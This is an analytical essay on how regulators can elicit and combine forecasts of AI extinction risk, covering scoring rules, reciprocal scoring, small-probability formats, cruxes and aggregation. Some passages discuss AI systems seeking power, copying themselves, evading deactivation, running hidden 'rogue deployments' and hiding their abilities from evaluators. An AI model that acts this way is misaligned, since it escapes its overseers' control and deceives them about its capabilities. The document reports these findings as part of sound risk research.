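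The logarithmic score penalizes mistakes about rare events more heavily, relative to other mistakes, than the Brier score does. Suppose the true probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is 3% (the AI experts' median in 2022) and a forecaster reports 0.38% (the superforecasters' median). Her expected Brier score is worse by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. Reporting 40% when the truth is 60% makes it worse by 0.04, nearly 60 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake adds an expected penalty of 0.036 and the second adds 0.081, about twice as much.

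In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores because these are more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. They also point out that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, whereas under the Brier score she can recover on other questions. This penalty might have deterred the tournament participants who answered exactly zero if their answers could have been scored.

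Some researchers would penalize underestimates more than overestimates, because missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. Karger and colleagues think this would confuse forecasters and make their forecasts less credible. They would rather collect honest forecasts and let policymakers decide afterwards how much worse one error is than the other. A regulator can account for the difference by setting a stricter limit on risk.

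### Why the usual scores fail here

Forecasters can't collect a bonus if humanity goes extinct, so a forecaster who cares only about the money will ignore the futures in which everyone dies. In the other futures, reporting a probability q of extinction gives her a Brier score of q². Lower scores are better, so her best report is zero, whatever she believes. The long wait also weakens the incentive, because at 3% interest $100 payable in 2100 is worth about $11 today, and most panellists won't be alive to receive it.

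Two people can bet on extinction by having the sceptic pay the worried party now and get the money back with interest if the world survives. But a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 justifies only about 0.04 percentage points of extra interest a year, so the risk of default would matter far more.

Even if someone could run the century many times over, the scores would take a long time to separate 3% from 0.38%. Each century that humanity survived would multiply the odds in favour of 0.38% by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Each extinction would multiply the odds in favour of 3% by nearly 8. If 3% is right, the number of independent, comparable cases needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is roughly

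ln 20 / [0.03 ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.9962)] ≈ 80

If 0.38% is right, it takes about 160 cases. For 2030, the experts forecast 1 in 5,000 and the superforecasters 1 in a million. Telling those forecasts apart would take about 3,500 cases if the experts were right and 15,500 if the superforecasters were.

A regulator can observe only one century, but she could find 160 largely unrelated events that each have a small chance of happening within a year, such as coups in particular countries or failures of particular banks. She could then check whether the events a panellist puts at 3% happen more often than those he puts at 0.4%. This would test his skill with small probabilities, but not his understanding of AI.

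### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled people's forecasts, so organisers can pay them as soon as everyone has answered, without waiting for the question to resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong track records and dividing them into two teams that work independently. Each person researches the question and predicts the other team's median forecast. She earns more the smaller the squared distance between her prediction and that median.

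A panellist who knows the other team is skilled and careful has to work out what such people would conclude. Her best guide is her own conclusion after studying the question. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a stable Schelling point, an answer that people settle on when they have to match one another without conferring.

Unfortunately, other answers can be stable too. Karger and Monrad's team imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If all three answer zero, none gains by switching. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too in order to win.

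This solution assumes that all forecasters who work hard reach the same answer. In the 2022 tournament, two groups debated the risk of human extinction from AI for four months, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

The paper also gives a mathematical model in which a forecaster puts weight α on being close to the truth and weight π on the prize for being close to the others. Her best report is

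f = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) / (α + π)

If a forecaster expects the others' average to match her own estimate, she reports what she believes. Otherwise she shifts her report towards the average she expects. Suppose she believes 3%, expects the others to average 0.4%, and cares equally about reporting the truth and winning the prize. She reports 1.7%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she reports 0.66%. A larger prize should make her work harder, but it also gives her more reason to conform.

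Karger and Monrad's team reply that forecasters do not benefit from assuming the others are biased if those others have excellent track records. This is convincing for next month's oil price but much less so for extinction by 2100, because nobody has a track record at that range and a worried expert can reasonably expect superforecasters to give lower numbers.

Private information creates a similar problem. A panellist who has read an obscure article might ignore it because the other team probably hasn't read it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help if the information is a developer's confidential safety test, which perhaps nobody on the other team can see. The best-informed panellist would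 then earn more by ignoring the test result.

Laziness and cheating are easier to control. Organisers can require visible contributions to discussions, keep team membership anonymous so that friends can't coordinate, and use more than two teams.

### How well reciprocal scoring works

The 2021 paper includes a randomised experiment. In early June that year, 1,284 members of the public predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. Members of a third all had the same chance of a prize, whatever they answered.

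On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group paid for accuracy, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the group with no incentive. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did better than the group with no incentive. The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87, though they spent a median of over two hours on the survey, compared with about 40 minutes for the public.

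On a second measure, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy, scoring −0.51 against −0.61. This measure used how far all five points in a person's range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, were from the outcome. It therefore penalised people for honestly giving a wide range, so the difference may not mean much.

The experiment is good evidence that predicting experts' judgments motivates people about as well as predicting events. It is weak evidence about extinction forecasts, because participants could look up current prices and case counts, and the outcomes were known within four weeks. The researchers also tried a question that nobody could ever score, asking two teams of a dozen top forecasters to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. They report that the two teams largely agreed and that the teams' recommendations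 still looked sensible in hindsight.

On long-run questions, the 2022 tournament scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers, but not on their own beliefs. This protected the headline numbers, which report those beliefs, from pressure to conform, but it also meant participants weren't rewarded for accurate beliefs. Hadshar compares everyone's beliefs with those of the fifth of each group who best predicted others' answers.

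| Median belief about AI by 2100 | All | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same for the other sources of risk. Hadshar suggests that if this skill goes with accuracy in general, readers should give these lower estimates more weight.

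One reason to be cautious is that the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Another is that superforecasters predicted other superforecasters better than the experts did, but were no better at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what their friends thought.

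The scoring may also have favoured low estimates because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If participants guess that superforecasters roughly share their own view, someone who privately believes 0.3% will score very well without any special insight, while someone who believes 20% will score badly. The 2025 journal article's finding that the most worried participants overestimated others' forecasts of AI risk fits this explanation.

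Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are more accurate on short-range questions. But when the institute later scored 38 such questions, the more accurate participants had not given noticeably lower estimates of catastrophe. A regulator can use reciprocal scoring to make panellists study the opposing view, but should not use the scores to decide whose probability to rely on.

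### Percentages or odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates were asked for percentages, their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the organisers first showed ten example probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for the number X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

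The new medians were 750,000 and 600,000 times lower. Next to that, the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters is tiny.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed. One thought percentages pull people towards answers between 1% and 99%, and that 0.1% feels low while "1 in a thousand" feels high. Psychologists have also found that people tend to judge a risk as larger when they see it as "1 in X". Another commenter suspected that the examples made the difference and proposed a test in which one group would see lightning deaths as percentages and another would see common events as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

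Changing the format can introduce errors even when no catastrophe is involved. *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, by Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson, reports five experiments in which people converted proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. They made systematic errors in reading the quantities, converting them and giving their answers.

The odds question probably pushed answers much too low, but that doesn't show that 5% is correct. Superforecasters and experts both gave about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for extinction from non-human causes such as asteroids, which can be estimated from a record of past events. The public's answer of 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause is 600 times lower.

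It is unclear whether experts would show the same effect. An institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are fluent with probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still transform the estimates.

Tournament participants were able to give forecasts far below 1% even though the questions asked for percentages. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the lowest nonzero forecast for AI extinction by 2100 works out to about 1 in 100 billion. Asking for odds instead might still have changed the participants' medians several-fold.

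Question wording affects even people who know about AI. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers who were given dates answered differently from those who were given probabilities, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar effect on every forecasting question in an earlier survey.

The institute announced a project on the problem in September 2023. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but overestimate them when asked to think about them, so asking for a probability may inflate it. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters' judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds whose true probabilities are known to the organisers. It was also testing new ways to ask for such probabilities, and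 was considering asking whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, that of a lightning strike. But the following year, Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

According to Morris, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a regulator should treat the second as if it were the first. A commenter agreed in principle but thought the errors mostly go one way, because people rarely think about one-in-100-million events and so say 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. If so, the errors already make forecasts more cautious, and treating every tiny forecast as a larger one would add the same caution again.

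### Breaking the question into steps

Most people have little experience with one-in-a-thousand chances but plenty with chances between 10% and 90%. A forecaster can therefore break an unlikely event into a chain of more likely ones, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the danger that AI systems will seek power against their makers' wishes. His argument concerns systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand how power works in the world. Hadshar lists the first four steps of the argument.

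| Step, supposing the earlier ones hold | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |

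The product is about 13.5%. Carlsmith's overall figure for an existential catastrophe by 2070 was 5%, so he implicitly gave a roughly 37% chance that events causing a trillion dollars of damage would go on to become a permanent disaster.

Breaking the forecast into steps makes disagreements easier to locate. Two panellists who say 5% and 0.1% can find out whether they differ over how soon the technology will arrive, how hard it is to control, or how well people would respond. The outcomes of some early steps will also be known within the panellists' lifetimes, so the organisers can score those forecasts.

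But small errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. If each of Carlsmith's four estimates were ten percentage points lower, the product would fall from 13.5% to 6%, and if each were ten points higher, it would rise to 25%. Two people will therefore reach very different totals if one gives slightly higher estimates than the other at every step.

The number of steps also affects the final estimate. Few people like to give a step more than 90%, even when it is nearly certain once the earlier steps have happened. Five steps at 80% multiply to 33%, and ten to 11%, so an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. A commenter on Morris's post expected estimates of extinction to come out much lower if forecasters worked in steps. That may be right, but it would not show that the lower estimates were more accurate.

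Dividing an event into alternative causes or dates tends to raise the total probability people give it, because each one reminds them of another way it could happen. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues warn of forecasters who give war in the next three years a lower probability than war in just one of those years.

The 2022 participants' answers allow a rough comparison between a direct estimate of extinction risk and one made by multiplying two probabilities. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% if cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Their median date for AI with a long list of advanced abilities was 2060, which suggests they thought such AI more likely than not by 2070. Multiplying 1% by a probability of at least 50% gives at least 0.5%, more than double the 0.225% these superforecasters had given directly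 for extinction from AI. For the AI experts, the product is at least 3% and the direct answer was 2%.

The comparison is loose because an AI with all the listed abilities might still not replace human labour, and because the later question asked about human extinction without requiring that AI cause it, which would raise the product. Still, the organisers could have learned something by showing each participant both numbers and asking which one they wanted to change. Neither number is automatically better, since the direct answer may be a guess and the product depends on how someone chose the steps.

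### A protocol for the panel

No one has shown that any method gives accurate probabilities for events this rare, but a regulator can at least check how much her panel's answers depend on the method she used. For extinction from AI by 2100, she could do this as follows.

1. Give panellists a short practice session on small probabilities with known answers, such as ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024), and show them their errors.

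2. Show everyone the same examples, spread evenly from about 1 in 6 to 1 in 10 million, so that the list does not suggest that the answer must be tiny. Assign half the panel at random to answer in percentages and half in odds, and publish both medians. If the answers are as widely spread as in 2022, thirty people per format will usually reveal a twentyfold difference but could easily miss a threefold one.

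3. Ask first for a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number within it. Show each panellist the answer in the other format before she confirms it. If she answers zero, ask whether she would really stake everything she owns against a penny.

4. Ask about intermediate losses of population as well, such as 50%, 90% and 99.9%. A fall to 5,000 people, the tournament's cut-off for extinction, means the death of 99.99994% of humanity, and some forecasters probably have a much smaller disaster in mind.

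5. Check each person's answers for contradictions. Extinction cannot be likelier than catastrophe, and a risk by 2050 cannot exceed the same risk by 2100. Do this with individual forecasts, because medians need not add up even when everyone is consistent. In 2022 the superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters came to 0.47%, less than half their 1% for any cause.

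6. Ask for the chance of each step in a chain that the whole panel uses, as well as a direct answer. Where the product and the direct answer differ more than threefold, have the panellist revise one of them or explain the difference.

7. Collect written reasons before panellists see anyone else's numbers, including what would make each of them raise or lower the estimate tenfold. Pay for predictions of the other panellists' answers and for accuracy on questions that resolve within a year, but leave each person's own probability of extinction out of the payment formula.

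## Handling a panel that does not agree

A well-chosen and carefully questioned panel can still give two sets of answers that differ more than a hundredfold. After experts and superforecasters failed to converge in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people from both ends of the dispute to work out together why they disagreed. Two months later, the participants could explain each other's arguments fairly well, but their forecasts were almost as far apart as before.

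### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists, whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. The organisers started their search for this concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

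Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The forecasters were estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

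| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the public and political response to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and governments were starting to take notice. News therefore seems to have influenced this group at least as much as the sceptics did. One sceptic doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

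### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the stalemate. The participants might have misunderstood one another, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or reasoned differently about the future in general.

The evidence counts against simple misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other side's view, and these lists mostly matched what their opponents had written for themselves. For example, both groups gave the difficulty of killing everyone as a leading sceptical argument.

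But the lists had gaps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's main arguments, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The concerned group left out the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon, which turned out to be close to the main point of disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems right. The organisers had recruited sceptics whose forecasts stayed below 1% through the 2022 tournament, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people. A regulator's panel might include more people with intermediate estimates, who could change their forecasts more.

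### The next thousand years

Both groups thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics saying it would never happen.

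In interviews, sceptics said they expected such a long delay because they thought some important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put the chance of this at 4%.

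A participant suggested asking about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The set included extinction, a halving of the population because of AI, and AI lowering life satisfaction in the median country below 4 out of 10. (The actual figure in 2020–2022 was 5.7.)

| When one of these harms occurs | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
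| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The bottom row comes from a separate answer about the chance that none of these harms would occur, so the rows above do not add up to it.

When the gap is measured as a ratio, most of the narrowing came from counting lesser harms rather than from the longer horizon. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increased the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer horizon then cut it to 10.

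The agreement about the next thousand years may partly reflect shared ignorance, since people with no idea what the year 2800 will be like tend to give middling answers. The sceptics' 7.6% by 2100 is more useful to a regulator because it shows that they thought serious harm from AI was quite possible within a lifetime. That figure is over sixty times their estimate for existential catastrophe.

### Starting assumptions

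The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that forecasts based on theory usually go wrong. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that humanity would soon die out, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

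A concerned participant, whom the study calls Teshi, described the two habits of thought as "default-success" and "default-failure". They can lead to very different probabilities. Someone who thinks a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance, would put its probability at 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Someone who thinks survival requires four things to go right, each with a 95% chance, would put the probability of catastrophe at 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. These figures are close to the two groups' medians, although neither person made an unreasonable estimate at any step.

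Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Commenters on the institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One said the concerned group might trust such arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. A third said that a long argument probably isn't good enough if it doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The same commenter added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right.

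The study covered only one subject, so it cannot show whether the disagreement is specific to AI or comes from the forecasters' temperaments. Forecasters have come closer to agreement about biological risk, which suggests that both play a part. A regulator could learn more by asking the same panel a few unrelated long-range questions and checking whether the same people end up disagreeing with each other.

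### Measuring a crux

The remaining explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, events would settle the dispute fairly soon. To test this, the organisers and participants collected about 250 possible cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's view of the long-term risk. The participants then made forecasts on 37 questions, all but one of which would resolve by about 2030.

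Suppose a panellist puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that testers will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030, and if they do, she will raise her estimate to 35%. If they don't, she has to lower it to 15%, because her two possible future estimates must average out to her present one:

0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%

The value of information of this question is the improvement she expects in her logarithmic score on the catastrophe question once she knows the answer. When her estimate moves from p to q, the expected improvement, judged by her new estimate, is

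K = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This comes to 0.061 for a move from 20% to 35%, and 0.0084 for a move from 20% to 15%. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.25 × 0.061 + 0.75 × 0.0084 ≈ 0.0215

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.50 to her, so the test result is worth about 4% of that. In the study, each person's best question was typically worth 5% to 10%.

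A dramatic event can have a low value of information if nobody expects it. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. But the sceptics thought these disasters had about a 1 in 400 chance of happening, so they expected to learn very little from asking whether they would.

The value of discrimination measures how much closer an answer should bring two people. The study's measure of disagreement between estimates a and b works out as the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds:

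D = (a − b) × [ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b))]

The value of discrimination is two people's current disagreement, D, minus the D expected once the answer is known. It is negative when the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The best crux for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with a typical pair of opponents, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

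| Chance of existential catastrophe | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2%, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

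or 1 point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. (The study gives the expected gap as 21.48 points, apparently because the researchers applied the 5.35% to the gap in percentage points.)

The gap narrows mainly if evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. But Yael can't expect to become less worried, because the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by her own probabilities, is the 22.9% she holds today. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the bad news is less likely than she does. If two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, learning the answer can't be expected to narrow their gap in percentage points. A good crux therefore has to be a question whose answer they already disagree about, and the groups' disagreements about 2030 were too small to account for a 20-point gap in their forecasts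 for 2100.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%.

The sceptics and the concerned group differed on which evidence mattered. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median probability of AI extinction to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast in response to those researchers, so this question was likely to widen the gap. A US law requiring tests before deployment had no value as a crux for the median member of either group.

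Even people on the same side sometimes interpreted the same event in opposite ways. Five concerned participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points if evaluators found the three abilities. Another would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system would hide its abilities, so one that displayed them was probably safe. Participants also disagreed about what a year of economic growth above 15% would mean. Ten thought it would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four thought it would make no difference.

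These conditional forecasts were also unstable. In a ten-minute exercise, the concerned group gave a median 37% chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters. When they spent about an hour on the question, their median was 17%. A regulator should give panellists time for such questions, and treat a ranking of cruxes from eleven people per side as suggestions.

### Looking for better cruxes

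Perhaps the participants failed to think of the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee started from the risk of extinction by 2100 and worked back to earlier events that would raise or lower it, producing a branching diagram of conditional probabilities. The researchers turned the results into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their minds.

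Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the most informative was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It was 3.6% as informative as perfect foresight, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the websites.

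The interviews clearly produced better questions, but even the best of all 75 scored only 6.3%. It asked about AI causing mass deaths and governments failing to respond well. The ratings came from eight sceptical forecasters, who made many of them in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues found that superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, while experts were more interested in advanced abilities and in whether developers had aligned their systems with human wishes. A regulator could get much of the benefit cheaply by interviewing a few people from each camp and writing one or two questions from each interview.

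### What has happened to the cruxes since 2023

Some cruxes from the 2023 study will matter little to the dispute however they resolve. One was whether AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic thought this more likely (20%) than the median concerned participant did (10%). But the median sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.12% chance if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's median for catastrophe was slightly lower if AI succeeded than if it didn't.

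The question about dangerous autonomous abilities is still open, but the evidence has moved towards yes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge. But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes the evaluators' judgement that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. On that evidence, as of March 2026, AI had not met the condition about avoiding deactivation.

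More recently, in October 2026, Anthropic reported self-copying experiments in which small models could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). The company thought such models might be only months from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. Incidents have also occurred outside the laboratory. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

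With four years to go, the sceptics' 1% now looks much too low, and the concerned group's 25% may be too low as well. This favours the concerned group on AI progress, as the benchmark forecasts did. But even if evaluators do find all three abilities, the argument about catastrophe would continue, because the median sceptic expected to raise their probability of catastrophe to 1% in that case, still far below the concerned group's.

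Panellists may not change their forecasts as they predicted. In 2023, concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their forecasts, but some then lowered them because politicians had begun to pay attention. A regulator should ask the same panellists for a new estimate whenever a crux resolves, rather than rely on what they said they would do.

### Turning two camps into one number

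Suppose half of a panel says 0.12% and the other half 20%. The mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of odds, the formula that the Samotsvety forecasters used, gives 1.7%:

√(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.0173, and 0.0173/1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The median is unstable when a panel is evenly split between two camps. If one camp estimates 0.12% and the other 20%, the median is about 10%, but it jumps to 0.12% or 20% if one person changes sides.

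The next table applies the three formulas to a real panel, using the final forecasts of all 22 participants in the 2023 study. It also shows how the results would have changed if one person had moved between 20% and 0.12%.

| Formula | Actual forecasts | One more sceptic | One more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.9% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Median | 2.2% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

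The actual median depended on two people, the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%. If one person had changed sides, the median could have been 2.6 times as high.

The mean makes sense if a regulator thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, because her own probability of catastrophe should then be halfway between theirs. But the sceptics' level of confidence barely affects the mean. If they all cut their forecasts from 0.12% to one in a million, it would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%.

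Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the sceptics' confidence much more influence than taking the mean of the probabilities. If every panellist learns something that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double, which is not true of the mean of the probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use the geometric mean of odds to combine forecasts of cruxes, note that the combined chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Geometric means of the probabilities themselves may not. For forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, they give a 1.5% chance of catastrophe and an 89.4% chance of no catastrophe.

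However, the formula is very sensitive to tiny probabilities that people cannot estimate reliably. Two of the sceptics ended at one in a million, and leaving them out would raise the combined figure from 1.2% to 3.0%. A typing error that made one of those two forecasts a thousand times smaller would cut the 1.2% by about a quarter, and a single answer of exactly zero would make the combined figure zero.

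The mean is the easiest formula to defend for a regulator who wants to estimate expected harm and has no reason to trust one camp more. But a balanced panel is not evidence that both camps are equally likely to be right. The 2023 panel was designed to have eleven people from each side. If it had included five concerned participants and seventeen sceptics with the same typical views, the mean would have been under 5%.

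### Weighting panellists by performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for giving more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Analysts have used it for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. The experts answer questions about quantities whose true values only the analyst knows. For each quantity, they give a low, middle and high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

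About one true value in ten should fall outside an expert's 90% range. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An information score rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise experts could do well by making their ranges very wide. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

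Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions by giving a middle value and a range. The true value falls outside the first expert's range once, the second's four times, and the third's six times. If the other true values are spread evenly around their middle values, the experts get calibration scores of about 0.68, 0.10, and 0.002. With a cut-off of 0.05 and equally narrow ranges, the first expert gets 87% of the weight, the second gets 13%, and the third gets none.

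The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. An engineer who gives good ranges for the failure rates of known valves will probably give good ranges for a new valve. There is no comparable set of past AI catastrophes. An analyst could test panellists on AI benchmarks or laboratory trials instead, but the choice might decide the result, because benchmarks would favour the domain experts and laboratory trials would favour the superforecasters. Accuracy on either has also been only weakly related to people's estimates of catastrophic risk.

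The choice of weights matters a lot when a panel has two camps. Suppose the 87% weight goes to a sceptic who says 0.12% and the 13% weight to a concerned expert who says 20%. The weighted average is 2.7%. If their test results were reversed, it would be 17.4%. A handful of questions on a different subject would have changed the official risk estimate more than sixfold. A regulator can reasonably use Cooke's method for parts of the problem that have good test questions, such as how much a model helps beginners, but equal weights are easier to justify for the probability of catastrophe.

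### One number or several

A regulator has good reasons to want a single figure. She needs one to compare with a legal limit on risk or to calculate expected harm. If she publishes two, a company can quote the sceptics' figure, a campaign group can quote the experts', and officials can pick whichever suits a decision they have already made. A formula for combining the forecasts, fixed in advance, prevents this and makes it easier to see whether the estimated risk is rising from year to year.

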